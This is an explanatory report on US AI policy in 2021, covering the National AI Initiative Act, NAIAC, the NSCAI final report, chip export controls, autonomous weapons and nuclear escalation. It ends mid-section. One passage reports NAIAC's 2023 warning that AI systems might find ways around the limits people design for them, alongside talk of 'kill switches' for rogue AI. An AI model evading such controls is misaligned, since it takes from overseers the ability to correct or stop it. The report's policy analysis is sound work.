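# US AI policy in 2021: the National AI Initiative, the NSCAI final report and the start of NIST's risk framework

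## The National AI Initiative Act and the White House office it created

Much of the United States' later federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) took shape in 2021. In January, the White House opened an office to coordinate the government's work on AI. In March, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary advisory body, delivered its final report to Congress and the President. In July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical standards, asked the public how organisations should manage the risks of AI. Both the White House office and NIST's work on risk stem from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020.

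When Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act, the United States had no general law on AI, and policy came mostly from the President. Executive Order 13859, which Donald Trump issued in February 2019, had started an "American AI Initiative" with five lines of effort, which the White House summarized as more research investment, wider access to federal computing power and data, technical standards, a trained workforce and work with allies. A second order, in December 2020, dealt with the government's own use of AI. The technology was moving faster than these policies. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent text on request, in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT.

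The Act began as a science bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), which House members introduced on 12 March 2020. Such bills may never get a vote, but Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the US defence law, every year, so lawmakers often attach other bills to it. They added the AI bill to the NDAA for 2021, which also included ideas from the NSCAI. Trump vetoed the NDAA over matters unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. Even a draft report by NAIAC (2025), the advisory committee that the Act created, wrongly states that Trump signed the Act on 20 December 2019.

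### What Congress set up

The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) lists four purposes for the National AI Initiative, the federal programme at the centre of the Act: to keep the US lead in AI research, lead the world in trustworthy AI, prepare the US workforce, and coordinate civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies so that they learn from one another's work. Congress and NIST use "trustworthy AI" as an umbrella term for AI that is accurate, reliable, safe, secure, explainable, private and free of harmful bias.

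The Act defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This wording assumes that people decide what objectives the system pursues, which those who worry most about advanced AI doubt. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) reprints, adopted the same definition.

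Most of the rest of the Act sets up bodies and assigns them work. Section 5102 required the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to open a National AI Initiative Office. An interagency committee coordinates the agencies' programmes. OSTP's director co-chairs it with an official from the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation (NSF), in yearly rotation. The committee had two years to write a strategic plan for AI, with goals and metrics, and must update it at least every three years. It must also propose a joint AI budget each year and report to Congress on spending.

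Section 5104 created the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC). The Secretary of Commerce appoints its members from universities, companies, civil society and federal laboratories. The committee advises the President and the Office on thirteen subjects set by Congress, including American competitiveness and the effects of AI on jobs. Congress also created a subcommittee on law enforcement, whose first listed topic is facial recognition.

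The Act gave NSF a statutory programme to fund AI research institutes through renewable five-year awards. An institute can focus on a single sector, such as health or agriculture, in which case part of it must study the ethical, safety and security implications of using AI there. It can instead work on a problem common to all sectors, such as trustworthiness. Congress also gave a task force the job of planning a National AI Research Resource, which would provide shared computing power and data for researchers and students. The task force was to have twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organisations. They had a year from their appointment to produce an interim report and six more months for the final one, after which the task force would dissolve.

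The whole Initiative has an expiry date. It ends ten years after 1 January 2021 unless Congress renews it.

Much of this existed already. On launch day the White House listed what the Act had turned from policy into law, and the list is a fair guide to how much Congress inherited:

| Part of the Act | What existed before | What the Act did |
|---|---|---|
| Five lines of effort | Executive Order 13859 (2019) | Wrote them into law |
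| Interagency committee | Select Committee on AI (2018) | Made it larger and permanent |
| Research institutes | First institutes, announced in 2020 | Gave them a statutory programme |
| Strategic plan | White House updates from 2019 | Required regular updates |
| Yearly tally of AI research spending | Part of the American AI Initiative | Made it permanent |
| Technical standards | White House direction of 2019 | Added a framework for AI risk |
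| Data and computing power | White House priority from 2019 | Added a plan for a shared research resource |

The Office, NAIAC, the risk framework and the plan for the research resource were new. Putting the older material into a statute still mattered, because the incoming president could revoke an executive order alone but would need Congress to repeal a law.

### The Office opens

OSTP opened the Office on 12 January 2021, eight days before Biden took over from Trump. OSTP had shrunk during the Trump years, so the Office began inside a small organisation. Its founding director, Lynne Parker, a computer scientist from the University of Tennessee, stayed on after the change of president. In Senate testimony, Parker (2023) described four years at OSTP under two administrations.

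The Act gives the Office's director four duties: supporting the interagency committee and NAIAC, serving as the government's point of contact on AI, talking to the public (including civil rights and disability rights groups), and helping agencies access the tools and expertise that the Initiative produces. The White House described a broader role in its launch statement, which said the Office would oversee and implement the national AI strategy and act as the "central hub" for federal AI research and policymaking. The Office cannot regulate companies, block products or impose fines, and it does not award research grants, which go through NSF and the departments. Congress expected it to borrow some of its staff from other agencies. The Act also keeps the Initiative out of intelligence operations.

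The launch statement has seven bullet points on the Act and five on the symbolism of the Office's new seal, which shows an eagle emerging from a neural network. It mentions risk only once, in half a sentence about the standards work.

During 2021 the Office acted as a coordinator. OSTP and NSF named the members of the research resource task force in June. The Commerce Department established NAIAC in September, and the Office helped to recruit its members, as HSToday reported. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* announced the first appointments only in April 2022. The committee first met that May, so it missed the Act's deadline of 1 January 2022 for its first report.

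### Risk in the text of the Act

Congress put its most detailed language on risk into its instructions to NIST. Under the U.S. Code, by 1 January 2023 NIST's director "shall work to develop, and periodically update" a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The framework must provide standards and methods for building trustworthy systems, assessing their trustworthiness and mitigating risks. It must also set common definitions for terms such as explainability, safety, robustness, fairness and bias, and include case studies. It must not require anyone to use a particular product. Read strictly, the deadline applies to working on a framework, not finishing one. NIST began with a request for public views in July 2021 and published the framework on 26 January 2023.

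The Act requires NIST to support standards for testing AI training data and applications for bias. It allows, but does not require, NIST to support research on safety and robustness, including verification, security, control, and the ability to withstand unexpected inputs and adversarial attacks (inputs that someone designs to fool a system). Congress authorised $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2021, rising by a tenth each year to $93.7 million in 2025, but providing the money requires a separate vote.

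The Act also has a passage on research ethics. In it, Congress recorded its non-binding view that AI and other emerging fields can carry ethical, social, safety and security risks "as early as the basic research stage". It also told NSF to report on options for requiring grant applicants to include an ethics or risk statement, but did not require NSF to adopt any of them. The order to NIST, by contrast, focuses mostly on risks from systems that people build and deploy.

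The Act requires NAIAC to advise on "the state of the science around artificial intelligence, including progress toward artificial general intelligence". It does not define artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Safety appears seven items later in the list, where NAIAC must judge whether the Initiative adequately addresses ethical, legal, safety and security issues. The text does not connect AGI to safety. Its wording is consistent with Congress seeing AGI either as a milestone in a race or as a danger it wanted early warning of.

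The main contrary view came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, which called for enforceable rights against algorithmic harms. The Act offers very little by that standard. It gives people no grounds to sue if a biased system denies them a loan. NIST's framework is voluntary, and NAIAC can only give advice on "accountability and legal rights", including who is responsible when an AI system violates existing law.

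In the Act's defence, it came out of the House science committee, which oversees research agencies and does not write consumer law. A legislature that wants to ban biased systems also needs an agreed way of testing for bias, which is part of what NIST had to work on. That is a decent reason to do the standards first, but it doesn't answer EPIC's complaint, because the Act doesn't provide for any regulation to follow them.

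### NAIAC on general AI and safety

The AGI clause was dormant until 2023. On 3 August that year, NAIAC's working group on AI futures held a hearing, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, submitted one of the written statements. In *NAIAC written statement*, Bengio (2023) expected that misuse of AI would directly threaten the democratic process and national security within one to three years.

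NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023) followed in October and drew on the hearing. It listed "superintelligent AI acting in ways misaligned with human values" among possible long-term risks, alongside autonomous weapons and the concentration of power. It warned that AI systems might find ways around the measures people design to limit them. It also passed on some strong suggestions from experts, such as licences for certain systems and "kill switches" for rogue ones. NAIAC made no forecast, and noted that experts disagreed about when the longer-term risks might arise, how likely they were and whether any of them were existential.

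A second document from the same month, NAIAC's two-sentence *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), has the opposite emphasis, though the two are compatible. In it, the committee argues that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out its opportunities.

The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned on catastrophic risk, cited the clause in its *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), sent to NAIAC that October. The group argued for licences for the most advanced models and a registry of advanced AI chips.

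NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) defined safety very broadly, covering everything from self-driving cars that fail to recognise darker-skinned pedestrians to AI that helps people make biological weapons. It recommended federal funding for empirical research on all of these risks. It found the evidence for catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative". That finding rests on statements by two invited academics, Arvind Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, and dates from May 2024, so it is weak evidence about AI today. A report specifically on progress toward AGI is hard to find. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive list of the committee's work up to January 2025, has more than thirty titles, and none of them mentions AGI.

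### The Office and NAIAC up to 2026

By spring 2023 Parker was back in Tennessee and the Office had no director. In its first report, which was more than a year late, NAIAC criticized a "lack of clarity" about who was leading the government's AI work, according to Nextgov's *President's AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023). The committee asked the White House to fill the vacant AI posts, and JD Supra's summary puts the director's job first.

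Almost two years later, NAIAC was still asking for a "fully staffed and resourced" Office, with a director who would report to the government's chief technology officer. The request appeared in a draft report for the second Trump administration, which the committee approved on 28 January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025).

NAIAC still exists, at least formally. NIST's official web page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, updated on 22 July 2026, showed no scheduled meetings and an open call for nominations. Anyone who wanted to know the current members had to write in and ask. The page's summary of the committee's duties under the Act no longer mentions AGI, but this omission does not change the law.

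The 2024 edition of the U.S. Code still provides for the Office, but it is unclear whether the Office has a director and staff in 2026.

NSF launched a pilot version of the research resource in 2024 and later announced an operations centre to build on it, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). The committee approved a bill to formally establish the resource in 2024, and the bill's sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. The committee prepared the paper for a hearing on 14 January 2026, with OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, as the witness. The hearing was partly intended to inform legislation that would renew the National AI Initiative Act.

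## The NSCAI final report: what it found and what it asked for

Congress's spending goals for the National AI Initiative totaled a little over $1 billion in the first year. Two months after the Initiative began, the NSCAI recommended that the government gradually increase spending to $40 billion a year.

Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the 2019 NDAA to advise the President and Congress on AI in national security and defence. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the 15 commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The other members included Oracle chief executive Safra Catz, Amazon Web Services head Andrew Jassy, and senior people from Microsoft and Google's cloud business.

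The commissioners started work in spring 2019 and, as NSCAI's *Preface* recounts, made recommendations as they went, which is how some of their ideas reached the 2021 NDAA. On 1 March 2021, all 15 voted to approve the final report. It runs to about 750 pages, with eight chapters on defence and eight on technological competition. It also includes "blueprints for action", which assign tasks to each department, and drafts of bills and executive orders for Congress and the President.

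### The case for urgency

The commission's central argument has four steps:

1. AI will bring great power to the countries and companies that use it best.
2. China means to lead the world in AI and could do so within ten years.
3. The US government is neither organised to respond nor spending enough.
4. So the government must invest far more, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must be "AI-ready" by 2025.

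In the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners argue that a machine able to perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field, civilian or military. They add that people cannot defend against drone swarms or AI-run cyberattacks without AI of their own.

NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* acknowledged that most indexes of AI progress put the United States ahead of China, but argued that the gap was closing fast. Schmidt said at the March meeting that "we are ahead but they are catching up", as quoted in Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021).

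Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that the government's slow progress frustrated the commission's business members most, because they knew that large institutions can adopt AI. The Pentagon had some experiments and a few small programmes.

The commission set the 2025 deadline because it feared the US military could lose its technical edge within a decade. Being AI-ready meant having shared digital infrastructure, staff who understood the technology, faster purchasing and new ways of fighting. The commission listed these reforms but left the Pentagon to set its own performance goals, so it is hard to say whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

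### What the commission asked for

The commission proposed a White House Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the vice president and run day to day by a new presidential assistant, to write a national technology strategy. The National Security Council, the National Economic Council and OSTP already shared technology policy, but the commission objected that only the President and vice president could settle clashes between them, such as over an export ban that helps security but hurts industry. The National AI Initiative Office, then seven weeks old, had much less standing than the proposed council.

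Civilian agencies spent about $1 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2020. The commission wanted Congress to keep doubling the yearly sum until it reached $32 billion in 2026. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) for the innovation chapter says the money was needed because companies were hiring professors and graduate students away from universities, and the supply of trained people was falling behind demand. Some important work, such as methods for testing AI systems, might also attract too little private money. Schmidt and Work worried that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the biggest breakthroughs.

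Part of the money would go through a new National Technology Foundation, with a budget of $20 billion a year by 2026. The Defense Department already had DARPA to turn risky ideas into working technology, but the civilian side had no equivalent on that scale. The commission also wanted thirty more of the AI research institutes NSF had begun to fund. For defence research on AI, it asked for $8 billion a year by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion (Peterson, 2021, *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*). The $40 billion that Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment" is the sum of the civilian and defence targets.

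According to MeriTalk, the proposed $32 billion would have brought federal spending on AI close to that on biomedical research. That comparison does little to justify $32 billion over, say, $10 billion. A 32-fold rise would also have been hard to absorb in a field that the commission itself said was short of trained people.

**Chips.** The United States no longer made the world's most advanced chips. Schmidt and Work wrote that the vast majority came from a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China. They estimated that reviving American chipmaking would take "perhaps $35 billion" in federal investment and incentives. The commission also wanted a 40% refundable tax credit for companies that built plants. The goal was to have several domestic sources of advanced chips and to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology.

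**Export controls.** Staying two generations ahead also meant slowing China down. The commission thought it pointless to control AI algorithms, which were already widely available. It focused instead on the machines that print circuits onto silicon with light, because only a few firms in allied countries made the best ones. The *Blueprint for Action* (2021) that accompanies NSCAI's chapter on technology protection names two kinds, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) and argon fluoride immersion. It recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refuse licences by default for sales of either kind to China.

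The commission proposed much lighter controls on the chips themselves, warning that sweeping controls on general-use chips could substantially damage the US industry. Companies selling high-end AI chips to China would only have to report their sales every quarter and certify that buyers would not use the chips for human rights abuses, such as mass surveillance. The commission conceded that these certificates would not stop a determined adversary.

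Schmidt and Work called the shortage of skilled staff the government's most conspicuous AI deficit. Their main remedy was a Digital Service Academy, a degree-granting college that would train civil servants much as the military academies train officers. They also proposed a civilian reserve that would let people from industry and universities work for the government part-time.

The commission also wanted more talent from abroad, through easier visas and more green cards. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* reports that 85% to 90% of the top Chinese researchers who took doctorates at American universities stayed in the United States afterwards. But the commission wanted extra checks on visa applicants with ties to foreign military research.

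### The dispute over the race with China

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, wrote an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, on the commission's unexamined premises. Hendrix (2021) interviewed her about it that April in *AI and National Security*. Suchman argued that talk of an arms race helps to produce one by making spending look necessary and pushing aside the question of how both countries might reduce tensions. She also doubted that military dominance makes Americans safer, since the United States already spent as much on defence as the next ten military powers and dominance can itself create enemies.

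The commission did have a partial answer. It rejected a complete break with China, wanted joint research to continue, and proposed a regular high-level dialogue on emerging technologies. It also said that China's progress in AI would not be a security concern if the country were not run by an authoritarian government that threatened American interests. China was also competing. In 2017 its government had published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American restraint would not have ended that plan.

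Suchman seems right that "we must win" closes off a question the commission should have asked. The proposed dialogue is a small part of the strategy, and the commission never explains what winning would look like or when the race would be over. But an arms race that began with talk can still be real once both sides have joined it, and Suchman gave Hendrix little reason to expect that China would slow down if the United States did. Suchman's claim that AI is largely a marketing term for data analysis now looks much less plausible, but the argument about arms races doesn't depend on it.

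A later critique, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, is more informative about China itself. China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and its government has not pooled computing power as a serious state push for AGI would require. Chinese officials compare AI to electricity or the steam engine and want to spread it through the economy. This is good evidence against the idea, popular in Washington after ChatGPT, that the two countries are racing to build AGI and that the first to do so will win permanently. It is weaker evidence against the commission's case, which rested mainly on military and economic uses, because China would still be a competitor if it put AI into every industry.

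Transformer's evidence that talk of an AI race does harm is more troubling. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the Trump administration's new AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

The commissioners' business interests are another reason for doubt. Suchman told Hendrix that the commission was convinced from the start that AI needed more investment, and that its members or their institutions stood to gain. For example, the commission wanted OSTP to arrange commercial cloud credits for universities, and four companies that sell cloud computing, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, had people on the commission.

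Schmidt attracted the most criticism. In *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for EPIC, Winters (2022) pointed to Schmidt's stake in Rebellion Defense, which builds AI for the military, and to a 38-page financial disclosure that the public never saw. CNBC found that Schmidt had invested in an AI start-up five months after joining the commission, and in several more while chairing it. It found no indication that he had broken any ethics rules, according to an extract on Slashdot. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported that Schmidt had pursued personal and business connections with China's AI industry while warning Washington about it.

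At the March meeting, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft replied that the commission had consulted academics and civil society groups. He had also stayed out of the work on recommendations about the government's relations with the private sector. The commission pointed to five public meetings and more than 700 pages of published drafts, though some of this openness came only after EPIC sued and a judge ordered the commission to open its meetings and records.

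A better defence is that Congress wanted people who understood the technology, and many of them worked for companies that sold it. Their interests are a good reason to check each recommendation, but don't make the recommendations wrong. For example, relying on one plant near China for most advanced chips was a weakness regardless of who stood to profit from fixing it.

Winters also accused the commission of paying "lip service" to privacy and accountability. The commission asked for ways for people to challenge government decisions that involve AI, but not for the binding limits on AI that EPIC wanted.

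### What became of the recommendations

The commission spent its last six months lobbying for its proposals, especially for their inclusion in the next NDAA, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. In September 2021 it said on Twitter that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills", some of them already law. The number of bills is a generous measure of the commission's influence, since most bills fail and many of these ideas had other backers.

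The report probably helped to win chip subsidies, which look like its biggest success, but it is hard to believe that they would have failed without it. Congress had already set up the subsidy programme in the 2021 NDAA, two months before the final report, and the programme appears in the 2021 edition of the U.S. Code. It still needed money, but Peterson reported in the week of the report's release that supporters were already pushing for funds and that President Biden was in favour. A chip shortage was also costing American carmakers billions. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 then provided $39 billion in incentives for chip factories, slightly more than the commission's figure, and created a 25% tax credit (ITIF, 2024), less than the 40% the commission wanted.

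Schmidt may have had more influence than the report. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* uses lobbying disclosures and White House meeting records to argue that Schmidt and his associates played a major part in shaping the law, which could benefit companies he had invested in.

The factories are taking time to build. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded $30.7 billion across 40 projects, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that one project was complete, MeriTalk reported. GAO also found that the department had cancelled or paused awards in a related research programme on chip packaging.

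In October 2022, the United States introduced export controls that banned sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and restricted Americans from helping Chinese chipmakers, according to Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition*. The equipment ban was close to what the commission had proposed, although China had been unable to buy the most advanced EUV machines since 2019. The chip ban went much further than the commission had proposed. It stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to Chinese customers, whereas the commission had asked only for certificates and sales reports. The commission had also wanted the United States to act together with the Netherlands and Japan, but the United States acted first, and the two allies introduced their own controls in 2023.

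Nvidia kept selling slightly weaker chips to China, so the government widened the rules in October 2023 and updated them in December 2024 and January 2025. The commission had urged allies to pass laws allowing them to impose their own export controls. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025) found that many still lacked equivalents of the main American tools, but that most could restrict advanced chips and equipment if they wanted to.

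The commission has one direct link to the controls through Jason Matheny, who was a member. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the key work on the controls to a handful of people, including Matheny, who had overlapped at OSTP and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Matheny might well have pushed for controls if the commission had never existed, so this shows shared people and ideas more than the effect of a report.

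The Pentagon's new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office took over the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022. This fits the commission's call for stronger leadership from the top, but the executive summary does not propose such an office. Transformer reports that the department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. Peterson's figure for 2021 was nearly twice as high, probably because the two counted different things. By either count, the total was far below $8 billion.

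Civilian research spending fell even further short. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts it at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, when the commission's schedule called for $16 billion. That is still about three times the 2020 level, but the commission can't take credit for all of the increase, since its own *First Quarter Recommendations*, from 2020, noted that the President's budget already proposed to double civilian AI research by 2022. Private investment, meanwhile, passed $109 billion in 2024. Congress gave NSF a new technology directorate instead of creating the National Technology Foundation.

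The workforce proposals were less successful. Members of Congress had shown interest in the Digital Service Academy, but there is no sign that it ever opened, and Congress did not pass the immigration reforms.

No president signed the executive order that the commission had drafted to create the White House council. The council should have been one of the easier proposals to adopt, because the order didn't need Congress's approval. After the commission closed, Schmidt, Work and its executive director set up a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). In *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation*, SCSP complained that the United States "still has no process or person responsible for achieving technology advantage".

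## Safety, weapons and general AI in the NSCAI report

The commission wanted the government to adopt AI quickly, but it also warned that AI systems could fail unexpectedly and that armies relying on them could end up in a war neither side wanted. It gave each problem its own chapter. It discussed artificial general intelligence much more briefly, in an introductory chapter on the technology.

### Justified confidence

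*Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, chapter 7 of the NSCAI final report, set out the commission's standard for putting AI into use. The commission took the term "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard, under which people need good grounds for confidence in a system before they depend on it. The more they depend on it, the stronger those grounds must be. A program that sorts email therefore needs much less evidence than one that identifies targets. The commission set no threshold and left officials to decide how much confidence is enough in each case.

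The NSCAI final report argued for testing mainly on the practical grounds that if AI systems often fail, commanders won't use them and Congress won't pay for them. Safety probably does help adoption over ten years, but this is less clear in a crisis, when a half-tested system might look better than nothing.

Three organisations had raised this problem in September 2020: Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), a technical research centre, and two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). The commission's interim report had said that technical hurdles must not become excuses for inaction. The three groups' reply, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), warned that political and military incentives could favour speed over safety. The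 groups wanted the Pentagon to reward people who find flaws and to allow faster reviews only in rare and specific circumstances.

Chapter 7 draws on a longer framework for national security agencies, which the commission first published in July 2020. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) later released the framework separately in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*. The chapter covers five areas.

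**Robust and reliable AI.** The commission wrote that AI systems are often brittle near the limits of their competence, and that those limits are hard to predict. For example, a program that recognises tanks in summer photographs may miss them in snow. These systems can also show unwanted bias, and attackers can fool them. The commission admitted that there was less science on why, when and how AI fails than on the failures of other systems.

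The commission asked for more research on security, robustness and ways to explain what a system is doing. Since some failures would happen anyway, it wanted engineers to limit the damage. The AI component should check the data it receives and passes on, while other software watches for anomalies. The commission noted that this monitoring software could give spies a way in. It also suggested labels stating the narrow task that developers built and tested a system for, and new tests before anyone used it for another task.

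The commission wanted national security laboratories to study human-AI teaming, or how people and AI perform together, partly by continually testing systems with the people who will use them. People trust machines too much in some situations and too little in others. They also need enough information to step in when something goes wrong, without being overwhelmed by it.

The commission found that the testing methods used for older systems could not show that an AI system would perform as intended, and it called for "an entirely new type of TEVV". TEVV is the Pentagon's term for testing and evaluation, verification and validation, which check that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. The commission recommended that the Defense Department test continuously and build new test ranges, some of them virtual. It also recommended that NIST supply and regularly update standards,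 metrics and tools for judging models, their training data and their predicted outcomes. The recommendation for NIST overlapped with the risk framework that Congress had just ordered from the agency, but the commission put more weight on measurement.

Only the Defense Department had a dedicated official for responsible AI. At other national security agencies, staff did this work part-time and as volunteers. The commission wanted a full-time senior lead in every national security agency and each branch of the armed forces. It also wanted the National AI Initiative Office to house a standing body of experts in ethics, law, economics, cognitive science and other fields, who would advise agencies as needed. In 2020 the commission had planned to put a similar group under NIST and NSF. GCRI, FLI and CHAI had asked for that group to brief the government twice a year and publish its proceedings.

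Agencies told the commission that they struggled to see what their own AI systems were doing, and the companies selling those systems wanted to know what they would have to record. To improve accountability, the commission recommended audits, a special review of the riskiest systems, and channels for staff to raise concerns about irresponsible development.

GCRI, FLI and CHAI were more specific, and wanted testing to cover "tail risks", meaning unlikely but catastrophic failures such as accidental escalation or mass casualties. They were especially worried about interactions between separate AI systems, since each might pass its own tests and still fail in combination. The commission's call for "aggressive stress testing" is consistent with this, but a tester could satisfy it without looking for such unlikely failures.

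### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. Countries had been discussing limits on such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, chapter 4 of the report, the commission reached four judgments:

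1. Properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorises their use.
2. Existing Pentagon procedures can ensure that American weapons of this kind are safe, reliable and lawful.
3. There is little evidence that America's competitors have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The United States should not support a global ban.

The first judgment depends partly on how often people make mistakes. The commission cited a study of the war in Afghanistan which found that mistaken identification caused about half of the incidents in which US forces killed or injured civilians. Better recognition software might prevent some of these. The commission insisted that a human commander must still weigh the military value of an attack against the likely harm to civilians. But once a person has approved a target or group of targets, the weapon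 could carry out the remaining steps alone. A weapon that spends a long time in a city would need fresh approval more often than one operating underwater, where there are few civilians and conditions change less.

The second judgment is in tension with chapter 7. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve a lethal system before development and again before use. That is a serious safeguard against a reckless programme, but the officials' information is only as good as the tests, and the commission itself thought existing tests were inadequate for AI. The commission would have been more consistent if it had called the procedures a good start.

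To support its third judgment, the commission pointed out that Russia had used poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles in Syria and that a Chinese manufacturer advertised an armed drone as capable of autonomous strikes. Neither country had published anything like the Pentagon's directive. This is reasonable evidence about how open the two countries are, but weaker evidence about what their armed forces do in private.

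The commission opposed a ban on autonomous weapons for several reasons. Countries had not agreed on how to define them, and a loose definition might outlaw systems that the United States already used. Nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the code in other countries' weapons, which governments would be unlikely to allow. Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a treaty would mainly restrain countries that obey international law. It could also divide the United States from any allies that signed.

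Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, reviewed the January draft for the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports limits on weapons. Klare thought the draft was distinctly Cold War in character, with AI in place of nuclear missiles. Klare also contrasted the commission's confidence with the doubts of many human rights and arms control advocates about whether fully autonomous weapons can be trusted to follow the laws of war.

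The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes those laws, gave a more detailed reply in Just Security, an online journal, on 26 March 2021. It objected that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, and so does not know exactly who or what the weapon will hit, or when. A weapon that learns what to attack makes this worse, because even its developers may be unable to explain its behaviour. The commission had treated unpredictability mostly as a cause of escalation. The ICRC wanted more attention paid to nearby civilians, and argued that the law requires people to judge each attack in its context.

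In May 2021, the ICRC called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to attack people. Countries could keep other autonomous weapons if they limited their targets, location and duration of use, and if a human could intervene and switch them off.

The commission argued against a general ban, so part of its case does not apply to this proposal. According to the ICRC (2026), militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. The two prohibitions would still allow many of these uses. The ICRC also had a workable definition of autonomous weapons, close to the one the United States used.

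Verification is a much harder problem, and the ICRC did not solve it. A software update that no satellite could detect could let a drone attack without the operator's approval it previously needed. The commission did leave open regulating particular types of weapon if countries could find a way to check compliance. It asked the Pentagon and the Energy Department to work on this, for example by designing weapons that keep tamper-proof records for inspectors to spot-check.

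Five years later there is still no treaty. The weapons convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without opening negotiations on one, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left its content and legal status unsettled. The commission was right that Russia would be hard to bind, but according to Løvold, the United States was an obstacle too.

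### Escalation and nuclear weapons

The commission was more cautious about what might happen when two armies relied on AI. Systems might malfunction or interact in untested ways, and people or machines might misread a signal. Fighting at machine speed would also leave less time to de-escalate. GCRI, FLI and CHAI had called the worst outcome a "flash war". They cited a RAND Corporation war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, which suggests that such escalation is plausible but not how likely it is.

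The commission's best-known proposal here was for the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to make the same commitment. American policy already required human authorisation, since a nuclear strike needs an explicit order from the President. Russia was a particular concern because, according to public reports, it had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorisation. Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to promise that China would leave the decision to humans.

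Nobody could verify a promise not to automate launch decisions, but the commission thought it would help. It described the situation as "a classic prisoner's dilemma". Each country has less reason to automate its decisions if it is confident that the others are not automating theirs.

The reasoning is sensible, but "prisoner's dilemma" is the wrong name for the situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, so a promise that nobody can check is worth very little. The commission described something closer to a stag hunt, or assurance game. Each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too, and automates only out of fear that the other will, so reassurance can work even without inspectors.

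This also helps to explain why the commission accepted an unverifiable promise on nuclear weapons after rejecting a treaty on autonomous weapons partly because nobody could verify it. No government has much to gain from a machine that might start a nuclear war by mistake, while many armies want drones that can fight when the enemy jams their radio link. The United States would also give up nothing by making the promise. The one exception the commission recognised was that leaders who trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order might automate launches regardless of what other countries did.

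Its other ideas for preventing escalation were mostly diplomatic:

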